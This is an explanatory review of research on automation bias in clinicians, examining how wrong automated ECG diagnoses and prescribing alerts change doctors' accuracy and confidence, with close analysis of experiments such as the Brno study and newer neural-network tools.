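# Automation bias in clinicians: how automated ECG readings and prescribing alerts change accuracy and confidence

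## What is automation bias, and how can it be told apart from ordinary error?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists first described it in studies of aircraft cockpits, and researchers now look for it wherever people act on advice from software. Clinicians get such advice many times a day. Most machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard test of the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis with the tracing, and most electronic prescribing systems show a warning when an order breaks one of the software's safety rules. This advice can prevent mistakes when it is correct. When a clinician makes a mistake after receiving incorrect advice, the advice may have caused it, or the clinician might have made the same mistake anyway. Much of the difficulty in studying automation bias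 is telling these two cases apart.

### The printed ECG diagnosis

To record a 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes to the patient's chest and limbs. The machine measures the voltages between them and plots twelve curves, called leads, each a different view of the same heartbeats. Every normal beat produces the same marks in the same order. The P wave, a small hump, appears when the heart's two upper chambers, the atria, activate. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows when the two lower chambers, the ventricles, activate, and a broader T wave appears as they recover. Clinicians examine the shape, size and spacing of these marks for signs of disturbed rhythms, faults in electrical conduction, poor blood supply to the heart muscle and enlarged chambers (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*).

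Atrial fibrillation recurs in the research because both missing it and diagnosing it wrongly can harm patients. In this condition the atria quiver instead of beating. On the tracing, the beats come at irregular intervals and the P waves vanish, sometimes replaced by a rapid, uneven ripple. Blood that stagnates in the atria can clot, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Doctors therefore give many of these patients anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting and so also make bleeding more likely. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, put the rate of major bleeding on these drugs at 2.9 to 4.3 bleeds a year for every 100 patients treated. The lower risk of stroke can justify that danger for someone with atrial fibrillation, but someone whose rhythm was always normal faces it without any benefit.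 They may face it for years, since a diagnosis tends to persist once made.

Computer readings of heart rhythm date from the mid-1970s, according to the hospital NewYork-Presbyterian (2005). Older programs measure the tracing (the heart rate, the length of each wave, the gaps between waves) and then compare the measurements with criteria that their programmers wrote. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, give the example of the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. If the interval is longer than 200 milliseconds, the program prints "first-degree heart block", meaning that the signal passes slowly from the atria to the ventricles.

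The rule for atrial fibrillation is harder to state. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that describes it in detail for the standard resting ECG. They thought it likely that programs look for irregular gaps between QRS complexes combined with P waves that are undetectable or multiple and irregular. Such a rule would explain the usual mistakes. Early extra beats make an otherwise normal rhythm irregular, and electrical noise can hide real P waves or create false ones. In one recording the patient's left leg was moving, and the software printed "atrial flutter", a related rhythm disorder that doctors also treat with anticoagulants. The false waves did not appear in lead I, which compares only the two arms, so a reader who checked that lead could have recognised the mistake.

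Newer programs use neural networks. Engineers train them on thousands of ECGs, each labelled with a diagnosis. The criteria emerge from training and can involve patterns across the whole tracing that no programmer specified. Sau and Ng judge that this approach could be more accurate than fixed rules, but its results are harder to check. A clinician who doubts a rule-based program's diagnosis of heart block can measure the PR interval and compare it with the 200-millisecond limit. A neural network has no such limit, and aids such as maps of the stretches of tracing that most influenced the result explain it only in part. Shaulian and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still count rule-based programs as an important part of everyday electrocardiography, with neural networks as a complement. Most of the evidence about how clinicians respond to automated diagnoses comes from rule-based programs.

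The automated diagnosis is meant to be provisional, whichever program produced it. A clinician is supposed to over-read it, which means checking it against the tracing and confirming or correcting it. The clinician can normally see the printed diagnosis while doing so.

### The prescribing alert

Decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. In prescribing, it usually takes the form of an alert. When a doctor enters a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and stored rules about doses, allergies, illnesses and drug combinations. If the order matches a rule, a warning appears on the screen.

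Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system that shows the usual sequence of a prescribing alert. The alert appeared as soon as the user had entered the prescription, and gave a general warning about the type of problem, followed by the details. The user could remove the drug, or enter a reason for overriding the alert and prescribe it anyway. A link in the alert opened the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard drug reference, which users could also open at any other time. Consulting it is an example of verification, which means checking the machine's output against independent evidence, such as the tracing itself in the case of an ECG.

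An alert system can fail by warning about a safe prescription (a false alert) or by giving no warning about an unsafe one (a missed alert). An alert can be missed because the system's rules don't cover the danger or because the patient's record omits a relevant fact, such as an allergy that a colleague noted only in a letter. A false alert shows a drug name and a reason that the prescriber can look up, but a missed alert leaves the screen looking just as it would after a safe order, so nothing on it prompts a check.

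### From the cockpit to the clinic

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave automation bias its standard definition: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted by Lyell and colleagues. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, whether or not the decision is right. A doctor who copies every automated diagnosis without looking at the tracing will be right whenever the machine is right, so an observer would not notice a problem until the machine was wrong.

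Interest in automation bias came from aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and detecting faults. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students completed a simulated flight on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, track their position on a map and respond when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt when it should have six times and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

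Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them contradicted each one. But they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 against 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid was usually right.

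Skitka called these failures omission errors and commission errors, and medical researchers have kept the terms. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on its wrong advice. In prescribing, a doctor makes an omission error by ordering a penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy when no alert appears, and a commission error by withholding a safe and needed drug because of a false alert. With ECGs, a doctor makes a commission error by accepting a printed "atrial fibrillation" on a normal rhythm with a few early beats, and perhaps starting an anticoagulant. Missing real atrial fibrillation because the printout gives the rhythm as normal is an omission error. Cardiologists at NewYork-Presbyterian reviewed 4,297 consecutive recordings and found that the software had labelled 10% of the abnormal rhythms as normal.

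That last example is near the border between the two types, because the word "normal" on a printout is a statement rather than a missing prompt. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, defines omission errors to include those caused by false reassurance from a machine as well as those caused by the absence of a prompt. Clinicians can also ignore correct advice. Goddard calls this an error of dismissal, and it is a kind of under-reliance, not automation bias.

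Complacency, another term from aviation, overlaps with automation bias. It is poor monitoring by an operator who trusts an automatic system and stops watching it closely enough to notice when it fails. Complacency therefore leads most naturally to omission errors, whereas following a wrong recommendation takes more than inattention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction matters little for ECGs and prescriptions, since a doctor who does not look at the tracing is both monitoring badly and relying on the automated reading instead of the evidence.

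Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found that automation bias also occurs when people are doing only one task. The single tasks were typically diagnostic ones in which checking the machine's answer took considerable mental work, and reading an ECG fits that description well. Many researchers in aviation and process control had held that over-reliance arises only when people divide their attention among several tasks, so it was not obvious that findings from those fields would apply to a doctor reading a single tracing.

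### How much of the error comes from the machine?

Suppose 100 patients have a normal heart rhythm apart from a few early beats, and the software labels all 100 of their ECGs "atrial fibrillation". The doctors who review the ECGs correct 60 of the readings and accept 40. The software didn't necessarily cause all 40 errors, because the doctors might have misread some of those ECGs without it.

Now suppose that similar doctors read the same 100 tracings without the printed diagnosis and still write "atrial fibrillation" on 25 of them, because irregular tracings are hard to read. The printed diagnosis has then raised the error rate from 25% to 40% and accounts for 15 of the 40 accepted errors. If the unaided doctors had made only 5 errors, it would account for 35 of the 40. If they had made 40, it would account for none, and the acceptance rate would measure how difficult the tracings were.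 Interpreting the 40% figure therefore requires knowing unaided accuracy, which is how often the same kind of reader is right on the same kind of case with no machine output.

Studies of patient records can show how often doctors accept wrong automated diagnoses, but not how often they would have made the same errors unaided. Researchers collect ECGs from routine care, experts re-read them to find the wrong automated diagnoses, and the records show which of these the treating doctor corrected. In Swedish primary care, Lindow and colleagues found that doctors had accepted 36 of 77 wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter. Nobody knows how many of those 36 ECGs the doctors would have misread on their own, because they never saw the tracings without the automated diagnosis. Their unaided error rate may well have been high, since several of the false diagnoses were hard to detect and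 interpreting ECGs is only a small part of a general practitioner's work. Unaided error rates on ordinary ECGs can't be used instead, because the tracings that software misreads are not a random sample. Features that mislead software, such as small or hidden P waves, can also mislead doctors.

Records are even less informative without an expert re-reading of the ECGs. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians signed, and found that the wording had changed in 31.3% of them. The other 68.7% include both correct automated diagnoses and wrong ones that physicians did not correct, in unknown proportions. A low rate of correction could therefore reflect either accurate software or physicians who trust it too readily. Unlike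 simulations, records show what happened to real patients after an error, including whether a doctor prescribed an anticoagulant.

A more direct method is to ask for the clinician's answer twice. Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing cases each. For each case, the doctor chose a prescription, saw the software's advice, which was wrong 30% of the time, and could then change the prescription. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice is strong evidence that the software influenced the doctor, who had just answered correctly without it. Goddard calls such switches the clearest measure of automation bias. A count of all wrong answers after wrong advice also includes cases in which the clinician had already chosen the same wrong answer. In four earlier studies of medical decision support and online information tools, right-to-wrong switches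 made up 6% to 11% of all cases.

Those percentages look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. If advice is wrong in 30% of cases, a harmful switch in 3% of all cases means one in 10% of the cases with wrong advice. The rate is higher still among the wrong-advice cases that the clinician had right to begin with, the only ones in which a harmful switch is possible.

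Asking clinicians for an answer both before and after they see the machine's advice has weaknesses. People sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks them to look again, so a careful study also needs a group that reconsiders without advice. More important, the method may understate automation bias because it makes clinicians search the evidence and commit to an answer first, which are the steps that automation bias leads them to skip. In a clinic, the machine's diagnosis is already on the page. The method is also poorly suited to omission errors, because once a doctor has checked a list of drugs unaided, the study cannot show whether the absence of an alert would have made them stop checking early.

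The remaining approach, used in the invented example, is to give some clinicians wrong output, give others the same cases with no output, and compare the two groups. Clinicians don't have to give a first answer unaided, so they can see the machine's diagnosis from the start, as they do in practice. The comparison is most precise when researchers count only the answers that repeat the machine's particular mistake, in both groups. A reader who never saw the printout can still make the same mistake by chance or through an ordinary misreading, and the rate of such matches is the baseline to subtract. However, the result is an average, so it can hide changes in both directions. Suppose that the 75 correct unaided readings and 25 wrong ones had come from doctors who then saw the printout. If 17 of the right readings became wrong and 2 of the wrong ones became right, there would again be 40 errors,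 an increase of only 15 even though the printout had led doctors to change 17 correct readings to wrong ones.

A prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much an unaided comparison group can matter. In it, 120 medical students in their last two years worked through nine cases each, and each case contained one dangerous drug among several safe ones. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug, students prescribed it in 77.8% of cases (an omission error), compared with 49.1% among students who knew they had no alerts. When the software raised a false alert about a safe drug, students withheld that drug in 64.3% of cases (a commission error), compared with 7.4% without alerts. Missed alerts therefore raised the error rate by 28.7 percentage points and false alerts by 56.9, so false alerts had the larger effect even though the raw error rate was higher for missed alerts.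 The faulty software accounted for a little over a third of the omission errors and nearly nine in ten of the commission errors.

Skitka reported no unaided rate for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong instruction that a machine never gave. That works if the error is defined as following the instruction, but it works less well in medicine, where the harm comes from the false diagnosis or the withheld drug. Clinicians can make both mistakes unprompted. The 7.4% rate is small, but the corresponding rate for a difficult ECG can be far larger.

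*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) was the first systematic review of the subject and covered aviation, medicine and several other fields. Goddard and colleagues screened 13,821 papers and kept 74. Most of these studies were designed to measure something else and found evidence of automation bias as a by-product. Only four medical studies were similar enough to combine in a meta-analysis. Clinicians who were given wrong output made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the comparison groups. After weighting the studies, Goddard and colleagues estimated the increase in the risk of error at 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

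The effect is real but much smaller than the raw 54% suggests, because clinicians without the wrong output erred nearly four-fifths as often. The estimate is also rough. The interval treats each decision as independent, although the same clinician often contributed several. One of the four studies in Goddard's analysis compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with a group that had handwritten orders, not a group with no output to rely on. The other three were experiments on ECG reading. When Lyell and Coiera surveyed the field in 2017, still few studies had tested automation bias statistically against a control condition.

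## How does a wrong automated diagnosis change the accuracy of ECG readers?

A wrong automated diagnosis makes readers less accurate than they would be with no diagnosis at all. In the two experiments that allow an estimate, accuracy fell by 8 or 9 percentage points. Readers accept wrong diagnoses far more often than that, but many who do would have misread the ECG anyway. Wrong diagnoses can also cause harm that accuracy doesn't measure. In a third experiment, a wrong printout had no detectable effect on how doctors read the ECG, but three times as many recommended an invasive treatment.

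### The first trials

Early researchers mainly wanted to know whether automated diagnoses helped. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted ECGs from 180 patients whose diagnoses the researchers knew from evidence other than the ECG. The readers were right 54% of the time on their own and 62% of the time after seeing the computer's report. The computer was right 76% of the time, so the readers would have done better by copying it. They evidently rejected much correct advice, but we can't tell from these averages how much wrong advice they accepted.

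Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, ran a randomised trial with 40 family doctors and general internists in and around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each doctor read the same ten ECGs, which came with short case descriptions based on real visits, and gave a diagnosis. Half of the doctors also received the computer's report with each ECG. They spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG than the doctors without reports, and agreed more often with the patient's actual diagnosis. Agreement improved most clearly in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it.

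The doctors with reports also gave diagnoses that matched the report more often than the other group did, even when the report was wrong. Two of the ten ECGs had a wrong rhythm diagnosis in the report. According to Lindow and colleagues, only 24% of the doctors corrected one and 10% corrected the other, or about five and two doctors in a group of 20. These figures do not measure the report's effect without the corresponding rates for the doctors who had no reports.

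Cardiologists fared better in an experiment by Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*. Each of 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs, made up of 40 pairs of clinically similar tracings. Only one tracing in each pair came with an automated diagnosis, so the researchers could measure its effect without showing anyone the same tracing twice. The automated diagnosis cut reading time by an average of 28% and brought the cardiologists' readings closer to an expert benchmark. It did not raise their rate of false positives (diagnoses of disorders the patient did not have).

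This is the most favourable result among the older experiments, and it comes from the most experienced readers. It does not show that cardiologists resist wrong diagnoses, because Brailer and colleagues averaged their results over correct and incorrect diagnoses. The rate of false positives could have stayed level because the cardiologists ignored the computer's false positives, or because they accepted some and avoided an equal number of their own with the computer's help. The benefit was largest for ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses, where software should also make the fewest mistakes.

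Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, examined the effects of correct and incorrect automated diagnoses separately. As Lindow and colleagues describe the trial, internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw automated diagnoses for the first set only, and the other group for the second set only, so the researchers could compare aided and unaided readings of every ECG. Two cardiologists decided which automated diagnoses were right.

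On ECGs that the software had misdiagnosed, seeing the automated diagnosis lowered residents' accuracy from 57% to 48%. On ECGs that it had diagnosed correctly, seeing the diagnosis raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%.

Without help from the computer, these residents did slightly better on the ECGs that the software misread than on the others, although one might expect software and doctors to find the same tracings difficult. They still got 43% of the misread ECGs wrong. Seeing the wrong diagnosis raised that to 52%, so a similar group without it would probably have made most of that number of errors anyway. Some residents may have copied the computer's mistake instead of making a different one, which a count of right answers would not show.

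### When the reading stays the same and the treatment changes

All of these trials judged the computer's influence by the doctor's diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what the doctor would do next. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a brief case and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can be the start of a heart attack. The others had no computer reading. The residents interpreted the ECG and chose how to manage the patient.

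The wrong reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the tracing (P = 0.62), but it did affect their choice of treatment. Of the residents who saw the wrong reading, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others (P = 0.01). Southern and Arnsten would have missed this effect if they had collected only the interpretations.

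A written interpretation records a doctor's diagnosis but not their confidence in it, which can affect the choice of treatment. Southern and Arnsten separately analysed the residents who had wrongly read the ECG as showing ischaemia. Among these, 54% of those given the computer's reading recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those without it. One plausible explanation is that the residents with the computer's reading treated it as a second opinion that agreed with theirs, and so felt more confident.

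The experiment did not test that explanation, and the comparison behind it is weak. The difference is barely statistically significant (P = 0.048), and the comparison covers only residents who diagnosed ischaemia, when the computer's reading may have changed which residents did so. The comparison of all 105 residents avoids that problem, but it rests on one ECG and one case, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Even one case can show that a wrong reading can do harm without changing the recorded diagnosis, so experiments that measure only accuracy may understate the harm.

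### The Brno experiment

By far the largest of these experiments took place at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) collected 9,000 readings from 30 doctors. Tsai's trial had 30 residents and 23 tracings. The Brno doctors were fellows, on average in their third year of postgraduate training. Fifteen were training in cardiology, and the other 15 in haematology, oncology, gastroenterology or general internal medicine. All of them worked regularly in the hospital's emergency department, where they read ECGs.

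The researchers chose 100 ECGs from clinical practice, and three experienced cardiologists agreed on the correct diagnosis for each. Eleven were normal, 12 showed atrial fibrillation or flutter, 10 showed an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency), and the rest covered other common disorders. Of the 100, 23 showed a life-threatening condition. The researchers printed the tracings on paper without the machine's diagnoses and measurements so that they could control what the fellows saw.

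Each fellow read all 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round, the fellows wrote their own diagnosis unaided. In another, each ECG came with a single diagnosis, and the fellows either confirmed it or wrote a different one. Half of these diagnoses were deliberately wrong, so the fellows made 1,500 readings after seeing a wrong diagnosis. Half of the fellows started with the unaided round and half with the single-diagnosis round. In the last round, everyone chose among four suggested diagnoses, a format that might reduce over-reliance. The fellows also rated their confidence in every answer.

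Two experienced cardiologists graded the answers as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. They reserved the last grade for errors that could leave an emergency untreated or lead to unnecessary and possibly dangerous treatment. For example, one tracing showed a heart attack together with right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. They graded an answer that named only the block as dangerously incorrect.

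When the single diagnosis was right, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the other fellows 87.5% of the time. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows still agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. This difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13), as each had only 15 fellows.

These acceptance rates need to be compared with how often readers make the same wrong diagnosis unaided. Novotny and colleagues had the fellows' unaided answers to the same ECGs, but did not report how often those answers already contained the same wrong diagnosis. They did find that accuracy was significantly lower with a wrong diagnosis than with none. They showed the accuracy levels in charts and reported the size of the effect as odds ratios. After adjustment for specialty, experience and confidence, the odds of a correct reading (correct readings divided by incorrect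 ones) were 1.40 times as high with no diagnosis as with a wrong one, and 10.87 times as high with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one.

Fellows who agreed with a right diagnosis were correct, so their accuracy with right diagnoses must have been close to their agreement rate, about 88.5% across the two groups. If accuracy was 88.5% with a right diagnosis, the odds ratios imply about 50% with no diagnosis and 41% or 42% with a wrong one. The wrong diagnosis therefore lowered the fellows' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, close to the 9-point drop among Tsai's residents.

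Correct diagnoses raised accuracy by nearly 40 points in Brno, compared with 15 in Tsai's trial. The scoring may explain some of this difference. In Brno, the correct diagnosis was the one the three cardiologists had agreed on, so a fellow could earn full marks just by confirming it.

Fellows accepted a wrong printed diagnosis in 30% to 40% of cases, but their accuracy fell by only 8 points. This could be because many of those who accepted it did not know the answer. Unaided accuracy was around 50%, so a fellow reading a difficult tracing would often have been wrong anyway, and the printed diagnosis only changed which wrong answer they gave. That change can still matter to the patient, because one wrong diagnosis may lead to a dangerous treatment and another to none.

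### The larger figures from the same data

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the 9,000 readings and reported what seems a far larger effect. According to the abstract, when the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" for cardiology fellows and other fellows respectively. The abstract does not include the starting accuracy or make clear whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes.

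The drops of 43.20% for cardiology fellows and about 59% for other fellows are unlikely to be drops from unaided accuracy. An odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a fall of at most about 8 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms, whatever the starting level. The figures do fit a comparison between wrong diagnoses and right ones. If the cardiology fellows were right 89.6% of the time with right diagnoses, a fall of 43.20 percentage points would take them to about 46%, and a relative fall of 43.20% would take them to about 51%. The other fellows would fall from 87.5% to about 29% or 36%. Both sets of results are roughly compatible with the odds ratios, so it remains uncertain whether the drops are in percentage points or relative terms.

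The gap in accuracy between reading with a correct automated diagnosis and reading with a wrong one combines the help from the correct diagnosis with the harm from the wrong one. On the estimates above, help accounts for nearly 40 of the about 47 points. The full gap is useful to a hospital that wants to know how much accuracy drops when its software gets a diagnosis wrong instead of right. But it overstates, several times over, how much worse doctors read with a wrong diagnosis than they would have read alone.

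### How far the results carry over to practice

The most obvious peculiarity of the Brno experiment is that the fellows read the same tracings repeatedly. They received no feedback until the end, and half did the first two rounds in the opposite order, so general improvement with practice should not distort the comparison between those rounds. It is harder to rule out that they remembered individual tracings, but this would probably make the effect look smaller, because fellows who had already worked out an ECG unaided were better prepared to reject a wrong diagnosis four weeks later, and those who saw the wrong diagnosis first might have repeated it in the unaided round, lowering unaided accuracy.

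A more serious difference is how often the machine was wrong. Half of the single diagnoses in Brno were wrong. In Swedish primary care, Lindow and colleagues found that 89 of 988 automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter (9%) were wrong. The rate was 7% for atrial fibrillation and 34% for flutter. Even so, few doctors work with a machine that is wrong half the time. Fellows who kept seeing diagnoses that did not fit the tracing had good reason to become suspicious, but a doctor whose machine is usually right has less reason to check. Doctors could therefore accept wrong diagnoses more often in practice than they did in Brno.

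The researchers in Brno also supplied the wrong diagnoses themselves instead of taking them from software. Software tends to err on misleading tracings, and a wrong label may be easier to reject when the tracing is clear. Tsai's trial eases this concern because it used mistakes made by software, and accuracy fell by about the same amount.

The fellows in Brno saw only the tracing, although they had no time limit. A doctor in a clinic usually also knows why the patient came. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* (2023) describes several studies in which a clinical history affected how doctors interpreted ECGs. A history might expose a wrong diagnosis, for instance when the patient has none of the expected symptoms, or it might make the diagnosis more believable. It does not reliably protect against wrong output, which influenced Hillson's doctors and the residents in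 Southern and Arnsten's study even though they all had a short case description.

Most of the readers given wrong diagnoses in these experiments were still in training. A systematic review of 78 studies, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found average ECG-reading accuracy of 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. More accurate readers have more correct answers that a wrong diagnosis could change, but they are also better able to notice the error, so their accuracy may not fall by the same amount as that of junior doctors. Novotny and colleagues thought a similar experiment with consultants would be informative but did not have the staff to run one. Brailer's cardiologists were more senior, but their results are not separated by whether the automated diagnosis was right or wrong.

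### Neural-network tools

None of the older experiments tested a neural network. Newer studies do, but no 2025 or 2026 reader study of a neural-network ECG tool appears to report readers' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

The SGEM (2026), a podcast about emergency medicine research, reviewed a study in which 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists read ambiguous ECGs to identify heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The emergency physicians were right 65.6% of the time and the cardiologists 65.5%, while an AI model called Queen of Hearts was right 88.9% of the time. The doctors did not see the model's answers, so the study cannot show how they would have used them. The model missed blocked arteries in patients with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that alters the whole shape of the QRS complex, and ECGs with this fault were also among those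 the doctors misread most often. This suggests that doctors might struggle to catch the model's mistakes on such ECGs.

In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave doctors only correct diagnoses. They showed 23 hospital physicians in Würzburg nine ECGs, three with a written diagnosis, three with the relevant segments marked and three with no help. They told the physicians that the help came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. Average accuracy was 56% without help and 80% with the written diagnosis, so the physicians sometimes answered incorrectly even when given the correct diagnosis. The experiment could not show how they would have handled a wrong one, which Grundgeiger and colleagues name as a limitation.

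An earlier study, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), included wrong diagnoses from a simulated AI. In it, 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena read 20 ECGs with brief case descriptions. The AI was right in 70% of the cases, including all of the first five so that early errors wouldn't put readers off. One group saw the AI's diagnosis together with the tracing, and the other had to give its own answer first. Across this experiment and a parallel one on knee scans, readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. That result combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so seeing the diagnosis from the start could have improved average accuracy while making the wrong diagnoses more harmful.

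*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question with a real neural network. The tool it tests, MyoECG, estimates the probability that a patient has cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, from an ordinary 12-lead ECG. Six cardiologists with 3 to 11 years of experience first read 403 ECGs unaided. A month later, having received no feedback, they read the same ECGs in a new order, this time with MyoECG's probability and classification.

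The cardiologists were more accurate on average with the tool. They detected 67.8% of the cardiomyopathy cases with it and 56.9% without it, and they correctly cleared 84.3% of the other patients, up from 78.7%. Across 2,418 pairs of readings, 317 wrong answers became right and 100 right answers became wrong. For all six cardiologists, more answers improved than worsened.

The 100 answers that cardiologists changed from right to wrong could reflect automation bias, but Ding and colleagues don't report how many of these changes followed wrong output from MyoECG. Their other figures allow a rough upper limit. MyoECG alone was right for 82.9% of the ECGs and wrong for about 69, so the six cardiologists made about 414 readings with wrong output. If all 100 changes followed wrong output, the cardiologists switched from right to wrong in about 24% of those readings. The true rate is lower if some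 changes had nothing to do with the tool, and no comparison group re-read the ECGs without MyoECG to show how often that happens.

MyoECG's output is also hard to check against the tracing. The signs of early cardiomyopathy are often subtle and spread across the ECG, as Ding and colleagues point out, and are difficult to pick out by eye. Someone who doubts MyoECG's diagnosis may need further tests, such as a heart scan, to check it.

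Reader studies could report the effect of wrong output without collecting more data, since they already record each answer, the software's output and the correct diagnosis. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) reports this effect in another specialty. In the study, 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians categorised patients' throat conditions, then reviewed their answers with the output of an AI model that had analysed a voice recording. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, but it increased only in cases where the model was right and fell where the model was wrong. The clinicians were not clearly more likely to adopt the model's correct recommendations than its incorrect ones.

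## What does an automated diagnosis do to readers' confidence?

An automated diagnosis generally makes ECG readers more confident. They are less confident after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, but hardly less confident than when they read alone. Confidence only weakly predicts accuracy even in unaided reading, and a wrong diagnosis seems to weaken the link further. Doctors who accept a wrong diagnosis therefore can't rely on feeling unsure about it.

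### Why confidence matters

Doctors who are unsure about an ECG can compare it with the patient's earlier tracings, record another one or ask a cardiologist, but they have little reason to do any of this when they feel sure. Their confidence therefore protects patients only if it is lower when they have misread the ECG.

Calibration is how well a reader's stated confidence matches how often the reader is right. A well-calibrated doctor who is 70% sure of each of 100 diagnoses will get about 70 of them right. Meyer and Singh (2016) argue in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* that overconfident doctors may stop looking for information too early, asking the patient fewer questions, ordering fewer tests or failing to consult colleagues and reference works. Underconfident doctors may order unnecessary tests and referrals. In an earlier study, Meyer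 and Singh found that physicians tended to stay overconfident and keep their diagnoses even after new test results arrived.

Even when no machine is involved, doctors' doubts are an unreliable guide to when they need help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, the residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. The more confident residents were also not much more accurate, as average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy.

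### The Brno ratings

The fellows in the Brno experiment rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (not very confident) to 10 (very confident). Novotny and colleagues reported these averages for the readings that were correct:

| | No diagnosis shown | Right diagnosis shown | Wrong diagnosis shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 7.95 | 8.40 | 7.76 |
| Other fellows | 6.96 | 7.47 | 7.05 |

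Individual ratings varied far more than these averages, with standard deviations of about 2 points. (The one printed beside the 7.76 is 4.04, which is impossible on this scale and is probably a misprint for 2.04.)

Both groups were more confident when the automated diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, by 0.64 points for the cardiology fellows and 0.42 for the other fellows. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Compared with reading without an automated diagnosis, the cardiology fellows were 0.19 points less confident when given a wrong one, but the other fellows were 0.09 points more confident, so these averages don't show that wrong diagnoses lower confidence in general.

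The averages may also understate the effect, because each covers only correct readings, and the printed diagnosis influenced which readings were correct. A fellow who got an ECG right despite a wrong diagnosis probably knew the answer well and would have been confident without any diagnosis. The unaided average includes more correct answers that fellows gave with some hesitation. A comparison of the same readers on the same ECGs might have shown that a wrong diagnosis lowered confidence by more than 0.19 points, and that it lowered confidence among the other fellows too. The rise with right diagnoses may be too small for a similar reason, since right diagnoses helped unsure fellows give correct answers they would otherwise have missed.

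The most important confidence ratings for safety are those for wrong readings, which Novotny and colleagues showed only in a chart. The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously incorrect. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because they were also more accurate overall. But a colleague who judged a reading by how sure the reader seemed would have been more likely to trust a dangerous mistake from a cardiology fellow than from a haematology fellow.

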